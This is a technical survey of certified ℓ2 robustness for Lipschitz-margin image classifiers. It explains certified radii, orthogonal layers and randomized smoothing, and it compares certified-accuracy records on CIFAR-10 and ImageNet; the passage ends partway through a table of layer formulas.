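# Progress in certified accuracy of Lipschitz-margin classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

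## How does a Lipschitz bound certify a prediction?

A Lipschitz-margin classifier is an image classifier, usually a neural network, with a known upper limit on how fast its outputs can change as its input changes. Given that limit, a single run of the network can prove that no alteration of the image below a certain size will change the predicted class. Researchers compare these classifiers by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with such a proof. They have measured it mostly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and, since 2023, on the much larger ImageNet.

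Classifiers need proofs of robustness because of adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make the classifier err. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces their discovery to two groups that worked independently and published in 2013 and 2014. Battista Biggio's group showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimization problem. Christian Szegedy's group found that deep image classifiers gave wrong answers on images that a person could not tell from the originals. To offer a first explanation, Szegedy's group treated the network as a chain of operations and calculated an upper limit on how much the chain could amplify a change. The limit was very large.

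CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. The version of ImageNet used for classification has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, and papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images. Classifiers usually take in a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three color values, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet crop is a list of 150,528. Each number is a stored level from 0 to 255 divided by 255, so it lies between 0 and 1. The size of a perturbation is its Euclidean, or ℓ2, length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in these numbers.

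### Attacks and proofs

An attack is an algorithm that searches for an adversarial perturbation. If it finds one, the classifier is not robust at that image, but if it finds none, the classifier may still not be robust, because a better attack may succeed later. Stronger attacks later broke many defenses that had looked robust (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). In 2018, soon after a leading machine learning conference announced its accepted papers, other researchers reported that many of the defenses in those papers did not protect adequately (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018, *Lipschitz-Margin Training*). The most successful defense without a proof of robustness is adversarial training, which adds perturbed images found by an attack to the training set.

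A proof has to cover every perturbation up to the stated size, including those that no known attack would find. Exact methods always determine whether a harmful perturbation exists, but the problem is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero), and as of 2019 no exact method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods need less computation, but they either guarantee that no harmful perturbation exists or give no guarantee, and they may give none even for an image where the classifier is robust.

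Lipschitz certificates are conservative, so the share of images they cover is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy. The share that the model still classifies correctly under attack is an upper bound.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. A 1-Lipschitz function never moves two points further apart than they were.

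A classifier computes a raw score for each class, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class. If the list of scores as a whole is an L-Lipschitz function of the image, then adding a perturbation of length at most ε to the image moves the list by at most L·ε.

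Pick any rival class i. Let a be the change in the score of y and b the change in the score of i. These are two entries in the list of changes, so a² + b² ≤ (L·ε)². The gap between the two classes changes by a − b. For any two numbers (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), and so

|a − b| ≤ √2·L·ε.

The worst case is the one in which the correct score falls by L·ε/√2 and the rival's rises by the same amount. If the gap was larger than √2·L·ε to begin with, it is still positive afterwards. The margin is the smallest of the gaps, so a margin above √2·L·ε keeps every rival behind, and the prediction stands. Solved for the size of the perturbation, the certified radius is

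radius = margin / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this form of the certificate and a tighter one. The tighter form replaces √2·L with ‖w_y − w_i‖·L′ for each rival class i. Here w_y and w_i are the final layer's weights for classes y and i, and L′ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the rest of the network.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives the correct class a score of 1.30 and the runner-up 1.00. The margin is 0.30, and the certified radius is 0.30/√2, or 0.212. The prediction is therefore certified at 36/255 (0.141), the radius that papers report most often, but not at 72/255 (0.282). This argument cannot rule out a harmful perturbation of size 72/255, though none may exist. If the Lipschitz bound L were 2 and the scores were the same, the radius would halve to 0.106, and the prediction would not be certified at 36/255 either.

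A large margin does not certify a prediction without a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plotted the margins of two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network was 1-Lipschitz and had a certified radius of about 0.24.

A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself increase the certified radius. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 divides its Lipschitz constant by 100 and leaves every decision unchanged, but the margins shrink by the same factor, so the radii stay the same. Only the ratio of margin to constant affects the radius, and fixing the constant at 1 only sets the scale. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) used this point in *Pay attention to your loss* to argue against the common belief that 1-Lipschitz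 networks are too rigid to classify well. They proved that a 1-Lipschitz function can reproduce essentially any decision boundary between two classes. As a practical check, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, after giving the images random labels.

### Bounding the constant of a deep network

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to compute and is enough for a certificate, since overestimating L only makes the certified radius smaller than it could be. The usual bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. If the first layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the second by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short general proof. For a layer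 that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it lengthens any vector.

The product is often far too large, because it equals the true constant only if every layer stretches the same input change by its maximum factor. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might halve the first and double the second. Each has constant 2, so the product bound is 4. Together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A certificate based on the product would give a quarter of the correct radius, and each further layer can add another such mismatch.

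Tsuzuku and colleagues found that, for a small convolutional network after ordinary training, the product bound was about 39.9 times their estimate of the true constant. They based the estimate on the steepest gradient they could find, which can only understate the constant, so the real excess may be somewhat smaller. The other sources of slack were minor. The constant over the whole input space was only 1.13 times the constant near the individual images, and the smallest perturbation that an attack found was 1.82 times the radius computed from that local constant. When they trained the network to enlarge its margins relative to the bound, the ratio of the bound to the estimated constant fell from 39.9 to 1.42, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. Training can therefore remove much of the bound's looseness.

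One could also bound the Lipschitz constant only in the neighborhood of each image. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that Lipschitz-margin work prefers the global bound because a local bound often takes a lot of computation and must be recomputed for each image, whereas the same global bound applies to every image and radius.

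The other remedy is to choose layers for which the product bound is accurate. An orthogonal layer preserves the length of every vector, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. A chain of orthogonal layers also preserves length, so the product bound of 1 is exact for the linear part of the network.

Capping each layer's constant at 1 is not enough to achieve this. A capped layer may stretch one direction by 1 and shrink all the others. If each of 20 layers preserves 0.9 of the length along the direction that separates two classes, only 0.12 of it reaches the output. The margin is then about an eighth of what the bound allows, and the radius shrinks with it. In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019), Li, Haque and colleagues describe the same loss during training, where the gradient shrinks at each layer on its way back from the output. With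 two of the capping methods they tested, training drove many of a layer's singular values to zero. In an orthogonal layer, all singular values are 1 by construction.

ReLU, a common activation function between layers, discards information whenever it sets a value to zero, so networks of orthogonal layers tend to use GroupSort instead, which sorts the values within small groups. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the length of the vector they form stays the same. Convolutions, the sliding filters at the core of most image networks, are much harder to make orthogonal than plain matrices, and many later layer designs address this difficulty.

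Even then, certificates understate a trained network's robustness wherever its scores change more slowly than the bound permits. The certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the gap between the top two scores shrinks at the full permitted rate all the way there. Béthune and colleagues show that an ideal classifier with this property exists for two classes, and that its score is the signed distance to the boundary. Nobody can write it down for real images, because that would require knowing the best possible boundary in advance.

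### Certified accuracy and the usual radii

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε, also called verified robust accuracy (VRA) or certified robust accuracy (CRA), is the share that it classifies correctly with a margin above √2·L·ε. Correctness is required because a certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, and a network that confidently misclassifies a cat as a dog can have a large certified radius for that prediction.

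Papers commonly use four radii. The table gives the margin a 1-Lipschitz network needs at each radius and applies it to the example above.

| Radius | As a decimal | Margin needed (L = 1) | Is a margin of 0.30 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.200 | Yes |
| 72/255 | 0.282 | 0.399 | No |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 0.599 | No |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.414 | No |

The smallest of these radii, 36/255, allows only a very small change. A perturbation of that length could change a single color value by 36 of its 255 levels, or 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one level each. A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 levels in one value, or about 25 levels in each of 100 values. An ImageNet crop has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.09 of a level on ImageNet, compared with 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Equal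 radii on the two datasets therefore do not mean equally visible changes.

The radius 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018). Most of their experiments let each input value change independently by up to a fixed amount, such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10. For their ℓ2 experiments they wanted a ball of roughly the same volume, so they multiplied 2/255 by √(d/π), where d is the number of input values. This gives 36/255 if d is 1,024, the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but about 63/255 if d is 3,072, the number of color values. The smaller radius still became the convention. Li and colleagues adopted it, as did Singla and Feizi (2021) in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, and Hu and colleagues reported their main results at it as late as 2023. The radii 72/255 and 108/255 are two and three times 36/255.

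For a given model, certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, because a larger radius requires a larger margin. Every image certified at 72/255 is also certified at 36/255, but some images may be certified only at 36/255. At radius zero, certified accuracy equals clean accuracy, ignoring ties between scores. How steeply it falls depends on how the margins are distributed, so the ranking of two models can change with the radius. Suppose two 1-Lipschitz networks are tested on the same ten images. Network A classifies eight correctly, each with a margin of 0.25, and network B classifies six correctly, each with a margin of 0.70. At 36/255, certified accuracy is 80% for A and 60% for B. At 108/255, it is 0% for A and still 60% for B.

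Training can push a network toward either profile, because the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, determines how heavily a small margin is penalized. Li and colleagues used a hinge loss, which penalizes the network for each image whose margin falls short of a chosen target. Their target on CIFAR-10 was 0.7071, equivalent to a radius of 0.5, more than three times the radius at which they tested. Tsuzuku and colleagues let the user choose the radius directly. They note that if it is set extremely high, the best solution is a constant function, which gives every image the same label and so cannot be fooled by any perturbation.

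In cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, a multiplier τ on the scores has a similar effect. The multiplier hardly matters for an unconstrained network, which can adjust the scale of its own scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot do this. When τ is small, the loss is almost linear in the margin, so an extra unit of margin lowers the loss about as much on an image that is already safe as on one that the network gets wrong. Training then raises the average margin, even at the expense of hard images. When τ is large, the loss levels off once an image is comfortably right, so training concentrates on images near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

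Béthune and colleagues worked out the small-τ limit for two classes. The resulting classifier has the highest possible average certificate, counting certificates on wrong answers as negative, but its error rate can come arbitrarily close to one half even when the classes do not overlap. They argue that the default setting, τ = 1, caused part of the poor accuracy that earlier papers attributed to the Lipschitz constraint. After adjusting the loss, they reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network.

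Papers use "temperature" in opposite senses. Béthune and colleagues use it for the multiplier τ, so a high temperature favors clean accuracy. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies the same loss to object detection, follows that usage. Brau and colleagues describe a loss that divides the scores by its temperature, so a high temperature favors certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

### Randomized smoothing

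The main alternative for ℓ2 certificates is randomized smoothing, which needs no Lipschitz bound on the network. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the most likely class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up p_B, Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation shorter than

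(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32.

The formula is itself a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. For any underlying network, averaging over noise makes the transformed probability Φ⁻¹(p) of each class change at a rate of at most 1/σ, so the gap between two classes changes at a rate of at most 2/σ. The method's great advantage is therefore that it works with networks of any size and puts no constraint on their layers.

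The probabilities used in randomized smoothing cannot be computed exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a chance of up to 0.1% that a given certificate was wrong. This took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and they certified only 500 ImageNet images. The number of copies also limits the certified radius, which is only about 4σ even when all 100,000 copies receive the same label. A Lipschitz-margin classifier needs its bound computed only once, after training. Each certificate then follows from the scores of a single forward pass, with no sampling error.

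## How much has certified accuracy risen since 2018?

On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 58.3% in 2019 to 73.2% in 2026 for models trained only on the dataset's own images. With generated data (extra training images sampled from a diffusion model), it reached 81.7%. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports both 2026 figures. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy has risen from 35.0% in 2023, when the series starts, to 41.2%. Progress at larger radii has been less steady. At 108/255, a 2022 model still has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 among models trained without generated data.

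### The starting point

Lipschitz-margin training dates from 2018, but the comparable figures start in 2019. Later papers comparing certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 include no figure from the 2018 paper by Tsuzuku and colleagues.

The earliest model in those comparisons is BCOP, a network of orthogonal convolutions that Li and colleagues introduced in 2019. Hu and colleagues' 2023 paper on the LiResNet architecture lists BCOP with 58.3% certified accuracy at 36/255 and 75.1% clean accuracy. Li and colleagues reported that BCOP beat the best deterministic ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10 at the time, so 58.3% is a fair baseline for later work.

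### The CIFAR-10 record

Most of the models are named after a type of layer. BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterization), Cayley, SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) and LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) make a layer orthogonal. CPL (convex potential layer), AOL (almost-orthogonal layer) and SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz layer) keep the Lipschitz constant at or below 1 without requiring exact orthogonality. GloRo ("globally robust") uses unconstrained layers and includes the Lipschitz bound in the training loss.

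The later models are whole architectures. LiResNet is a GloRo network built from linear residual blocks, which add a layer's input to a linear function of that input. CHORD LiResNet, from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024), adds large orthogonal layers near the output. BRONet uses a more efficient kind of orthogonal convolution, which *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines with a new loss. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features. Kai Hu is the first author of the LiResNet, CHORD LiResNet and LipNeXt papers, so the text below refers to them by network name.

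The table gives accuracies in percent, parameter counts in millions, and years of conference publication. Figures for models from before 2023 come from later comparison papers, and a dash marks a radius for which those papers give no figure.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | 2019 | 2 | No | 75.1 | 58.3 | – | – |
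| GloRo | 2021 | 2 | No | 77.0 | 58.4 | – | – |
| Cayley Large | 2021 | 21 | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC-20 | 2021 | 27 | No | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL Large | 2022 | 136 | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LOT-20 | 2022 | 18 | No | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| CPL XL | 2022 | 236 | No | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| SOC-20+CRC | 2022 | 40 | No | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 38.1 |
| SLL X-Large | 2023 | 236 | No | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
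| LiResNet | 2023 | 49 | No | 81.3 | 66.9 | – | – |
| CHORD LiResNet | 2024 | 83 | No | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet-L | 2025 | 68 | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64 | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LiResNet | 2023 | 49 | Yes | 82.1 | 70.1 | – | – |
| CHORD LiResNet | 2024 | 83 | Yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 53.5 |
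| BRONet-L | 2025 | 68 | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 512 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated data, the record certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 14.9 points in about seven years, or roughly two points a year. With generated data, it rose by 23.4 points. The share of test images that the best model fails to certify fell from 41.7% to 26.8% without generated data and to 18.3% with it. The largest single step, from 70.1% to 78.1%, came between LiResNet and CHORD LiResNet with generated data.

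Much of the rise in certified accuracy came with better clean accuracy. At a radius of 36/255, BCOP classified 16.8% of the test images correctly but could not certify them. For the larger LipNeXt model trained without generated data, that share is 11.8%. Certified accuracy rose 14.9 points between the two models, of which 9.9 match the gain in clean accuracy and 5.0 match the drop in correct but uncertified images. For the largest LipNeXt model trained with generated data, the corresponding figures are 17.6 and 5.8 points. These figures don't separate the causes of the rise, since the same change to a network can improve both clean accuracy and the share of correct answers that are certified.

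Singla and Feizi's *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) extended SOC and reported gains on CIFAR-10 of 1.79 points in clean accuracy and 3.82 points in certified accuracy over the previous best. Lai and colleagues list the resulting model, SOC-20+CRC, at 66.5%, but the LiResNet, CHORD LiResNet and LipNeXt papers omit it from their comparisons. The best earlier model in the LiResNet paper is therefore SLL at 65.8%, so LiResNet without generated data appears to lead by 1.1 points, although its lead over SOC-20+CRC was 0.4 points.

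With generated data, BRONet leads CHORD LiResNet by 0.2 points at 36/255, or 20 of the 10,000 test images. Gaps this small are weak evidence about which model is better, and published figures for the same network can differ by more. For CHORD LiResNet with generated data, Lai and colleagues report 66.1% at 72/255 and 53.1% at 108/255, while the original paper reports 66.6% and 53.5%. Using the original figures reduces BRONet's gains at these two radii from 1.3 and 1.4 points to 0.8 and 1.0.

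The series also compares whole systems, which differ in layer type, architecture, loss, length of training and size (2 million to 512 million parameters). Size alone does not explain the ranking, since in 2022 LOT reached 64.3% with 18 million parameters and CPL reached 64.4% with 236 million.

LipNeXt still appears to hold the record. An October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues covers the LipNeXt paper and names no later model with higher certified accuracy. That is weak evidence by itself, because they chose not to rank methods by performance, but no newer result is known to beat LipNeXt's figures.

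### The record depends on the radius

How the three layer types from 2022 compare depends heavily on the radius. At 36/255, the smallest radius, AOL, LOT and CPL are within 0.4 points of each other, with CPL slightly ahead. At 108/255, the largest, AOL certifies 49.0% of the test images, LOT 36.3% and CPL 33.0%, a spread of 16 points.

AOL's 49.0% is still the best certified accuracy at 108/255 without generated data. The closest LipNeXt model, with 64 million parameters, reaches 45.9%. AOL's clean accuracy is about ten points lower, at 71.6% compared with 81.5% for LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues name AOL as the only model that beats LipNeXt on any of their CIFAR-10 measures, but in their own comparison SLL also beats LipNeXt at 108/255, with 47.1%.

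The same LipNeXt model's certified accuracy is 7.2 percentage points higher than AOL's at a radius of 36/255 and 2.8 points higher at 72/255, but 3.1 points lower at 108/255. If certified accuracy falls linearly between the last two radii, AOL overtakes LipNeXt at about 89/255, or 0.35.

Progress has also varied by radius. At 108/255, the record without generated data rose from 36.0% to 49.0% between 2021 and 2022 and has not changed since. At 72/255, AOL held the record at 56.4% until BRONet reached 57.2% in 2025, and the smaller LipNeXt model then raised it to 59.2%. Since 2022, the record has risen 2.8 points at 72/255 and 6.7 points at 36/255.

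Models trained with generated data have since passed AOL at 108/255. CHORD LiResNet reached 53.5% certified accuracy at this radius in 2024, and the largest LipNeXt model later reached 55.8%. Both also have far higher clean accuracy than AOL. However, these comparisons do not include an AOL model trained on the same generated images, so they do not show which design would be better at 108/255 with equal data.

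LipNeXt's records at different radii also come from two different networks. Without generated data, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it from 59.2% to 58.8% at 72/255 and from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues found that enlarging the model further kept improving clean accuracy while certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on its training images stops carrying over to new ones, and they blame the small size of the dataset.

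Researchers can also train a model for a larger radius. To compare CHORD LiResNet with randomized smoothing, Hu and colleagues reported its certified accuracy at four round-number radii, using models with different clean accuracies. The last column gives the highest figure at each radius among the nine smoothing results they listed.

| Radius | CHORD LiResNet, clean | CHORD LiResNet, certified | Best randomized smoothing, certified |
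|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87.0 | 69.5 | 79.3 |
| 0.5 | 74.3 | 52.2 | 65.5 |
| 0.75 | 70.0 | 41.7 | 51.9 |
| 1 | 68.1 | 35.1 | 39.8 |

The Lipschitz model for a radius of 1 had clean accuracy 19 points lower than the version for 0.25. Randomized smoothing, whose certificates are probabilistic, was ahead by 9.8 points at 0.25 and by 4.7 at 1, so the records for Lipschitz models were not records for certification as a whole. LipNeXt has narrowed the gap but probably not closed it. Linear interpolation between its best results at 36/255 and 72/255 gives about 72% at 0.25, well below the 79.3% for randomized smoothing.

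### The ImageNet record

The ImageNet series is shorter because no one reported a deterministic certified accuracy on the dataset before LiResNet in 2023. The table gives results at 36/255 in percent, with parameter counts in millions.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 2023 | 86 | No | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| CHORD LiResNet | 2024 | 83 | Yes | 49.0 | 38.3 |
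| BRONet | 2025 | 86 | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 86 | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 1,000 | No | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 2,000 | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by 6.2 points in three years, while clean accuracy rose by 11.4 points. The share of correctly classified images that were also certified fell from 77% for LiResNet to 72% for the largest LipNeXt model. On CIFAR-10, this share rose among the best models.

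Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads by 3 points on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255. That is about right when the comparison is with models trained without generated data, such as BRONet at 37.6%. With generated data, BRONet reached 40.7%, which is above the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and only 0.5 points below the two-billion-parameter version, which has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet. No ImageNet result is available for LipNeXt trained with generated data, so the combined gain is unknown.

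The improvement is clearer at a radius of 1, the usual one for randomized smoothing. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for this radius, setting the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. The two-billion-parameter model certified 22.4% of the validation images and had a clean accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for LiResNet. Its clean accuracy was still 16 points below that of the same architecture trained for a radius of 36/255.

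At the radii in between, Lai and colleagues report 30.3% at 72/255 and 21.6% at 108/255 for BRONet with generated data, while Hu and colleagues give no figures for LipNeXt. The LipNeXt model trained for a radius of 1 certifies 22.4% at that radius, so it must certify at least that much at 108/255, slightly more than BRONet. At 72/255, the published figures are not enough to tell which model is ahead.

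### Why published tables disagree

These papers report different numbers for the same model. Most of the differences are about a percentage point or less, but one changes which model holds the record.

Published certified accuracies for SLL X-Large differ. The LiResNet and CHORD LiResNet papers list 65.8% at 36/255, and the latter adds 58.4% at 72/255 and 51.3% at 108/255. The BRONet and LipNeXt papers list 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1% for a model with the same name and the same clean accuracy of 73.3%. The gap grows with the radius, from 1.0 to 4.2 points. With the higher figures, SLL would hold the record at 108/255 instead of AOL. Hu and colleagues found an error in the public SLL code that made the layer exceed its Lipschitz bound. This report uses the lower figures, which appeared in later papers and probably reflect a correction, though neither paper explains them.

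The LiResNet paper gives GloRo's certified accuracy as 60.0% and the CHORD LiResNet paper gives it as 58.4%, though both list a clean accuracy of 77.0%. The disagreement is odd because Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson, who created GloRo, co-wrote both papers. In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues trained a wider version of the GloRo network, got 58.8% with one of the original losses and 59.2% with their own, and described the results as higher than those first reported. That fits an original figure of 58.4% but not 60.0%, so the table uses 58.4%. The choice doesn't affect the record, since Cayley and SOC both passed 60% in the same year.

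The LiResNet paper reports 63.0% for SOC, while the other three papers report 62.6%. The table uses 62.6% because three papers report it and their figures also match at the larger radii. The date is less certain, because the CHORD LiResNet and LipNeXt papers credit the figure to the original 2021 SOC paper, while Lai and colleagues credit it to a 2022 follow-up. If the 2022 date is right, the 2021 record at 36/255 is Cayley's 61.4%.

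The name "LiResNet" refers to more than one network. The 2023 model had 49 million parameters and was trained for perturbations up to 72/255, because results were planned only at 36/255. Its successor, CHORD LiResNet, has 83 million parameters and was trained for perturbations up to 108/255 so that results could also be reported at that radius. The BRONet and LipNeXt papers use the plain name "LiResNet" for the successor without its generated data, and list it at 69.8%. The 2023 model reached 66.9%, so a reader who confused the two would credit the original design with 2.9 points that came later.

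Hu and colleagues got 69.2%, not 69.8%, when they trained CHORD LiResNet on real images only. The table uses the 69.8% from Lai and colleagues because they give figures for all three radii. For the version trained with generated data, the table uses the original paper's results.

Reported parameter counts also vary. For LiResNet on ImageNet, the original paper gives 86 million and the LipNeXt paper 51 million, but both give the same accuracies. Lai and colleagues list a version with 98 million parameters, a clean accuracy of 47.3% and a certified accuracy of 35.3%. The ImageNet table uses the original paper's figures.

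## How much did new layer designs add?

New layers account for less of the rise in certified accuracy than it appears from the published results. As papers introduced new layers, from BCOP in 2019 to CPL in 2022, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 rose by about six points, from 58.3% to 64.4%. When researchers later compared competing layers in the same network, with the rest kept fixed, the best layer beat the worst by only two to three points. The largest gain in such a test came in 2019, when orthogonal convolutions scored 4.6 points higher than convolutions with a capped norm.

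### Why capped layers fell short

In 2018, the simplest way to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant was to cap the largest singular value of every weight matrix at 1. Networks built this way lose signal with depth. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) showed that ReLU causes a similar loss even when the weight matrices don't shrink the signal.

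ReLU has slope 1 for positive values and slope 0 for negative ones. A gradient passing back through the network keeps its full length only if every unit that affects the output is positive. In that case ReLU changes nothing, and the network is linear. Anil and colleagues proved more generally that, with capped weights and any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on one value at a time and never decreases, a network whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere must be linear. Such a network cannot compute even the absolute value of a number, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

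The same conflict appears in trained networks. Anil and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a Lipschitz limit of 10, but the ReLU network's observed constant was closer to 8. Under smaller limits, more of the ReLU units stayed positive most of the time. In the worst case, about 10% were positive on every image and so acted linearly.

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that sorts its inputs within groups. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin or MinMax, and it turns (3, 1) into (1, 3). Sorting preserves the gradient's norm but is still nonlinear, because the input determines which pairs get swapped. By 2023, MinMax had replaced ReLU almost everywhere in Lipschitz-based certification, according to Hu and colleagues' CHORD LiResNet paper.

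They also required every singular value of a weight matrix to equal 1, not just the largest. They proved that this costs nothing for a network whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, since one can replace each of its weight matrices with such a matrix and leave the function unchanged. To obtain the matrix, they repeat the step

W ← W·(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00.

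One of their experiments separates the two changes. They trained small 1-Lipschitz networks to maximize the difference between the average score for real CIFAR-10 images and the average score for generated ones. The largest difference any 1-Lipschitz function can reach is called the Wasserstein distance, so a larger difference means the network makes better use of the slope it is allowed.

| Activation | Largest singular value capped | All singular values equal to 1 |
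|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | 1.62 | 2.08 |

Each change helps by itself, and together they nearly double the result. Certificates also depend on making scores differ as much as the Lipschitz limit permits, though this test does not measure certified accuracy.

### Orthogonal convolutions

These experiments used fully connected networks, and convolutions are harder to make orthogonal. On a 32 by 32 image with 64 channels, a convolution corresponds to a matrix with 65,536 rows and columns. This matrix is built from one small kernel, but making the kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal.

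Li and colleagues' BCOP layer builds an orthogonal convolution from simple ones. Each step splits the channel values at every pixel into two perpendicular parts, leaves one part in place and shifts the other by one pixel. The parts only move, so the length of the whole input stays the same. If P is the projection onto the first part, the step is a convolution with the two-entry kernel [P, I − P]. Alternating vertical and horizontal steps and mixing the channels once with an orthogonal matrix produces a kernel of the desired size.

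P keeps a whole number of dimensions, so gradient training cannot change that number in small steps. Li and colleagues proved that orthogonal convolutions with 2 by 2 kernels and n channels fall into at least 2(n + 1)² disconnected groups, and training stays in the group where it starts. They therefore double the number of channels and have P keep exactly half the dimensions. One group can then represent every convolution that the construction could produce with the original number of channels, but this takes four times as many parameters. The construction still cannot produce some two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions.

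In an early swap experiment, Li and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with different convolutions, averaging results over five runs. With spectral normalization, which rescales a convolution so that its largest singular value is at most 1, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 53.6%. BCOP, which uses orthogonal convolutions, raised it to 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Clean accuracy rose by the same amount, from 67.5% to 72.2%, so the orthogonal layers mainly made the network a better classifier. (The LiResNet paper lists a higher clean accuracy for BCOP, 75.1%.) A fully connected network of the kind Anil and colleagues had proposed reached 50.0% certified accuracy.

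### What the later layers changed

Most later designs turn a matrix V of free parameters into a layer that is 1-Lipschitz for any V. The table adapts formulas from the tutorial by Brau and colleagues to a common notation. A is V − Vᵀ, σ is ReLU and b is a list of offsets. D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the sums of the absolute values in each row of VᵀV. SLL also weights these sums with extra positive parameters.

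| Layer | Year | Output for an input x |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ x |
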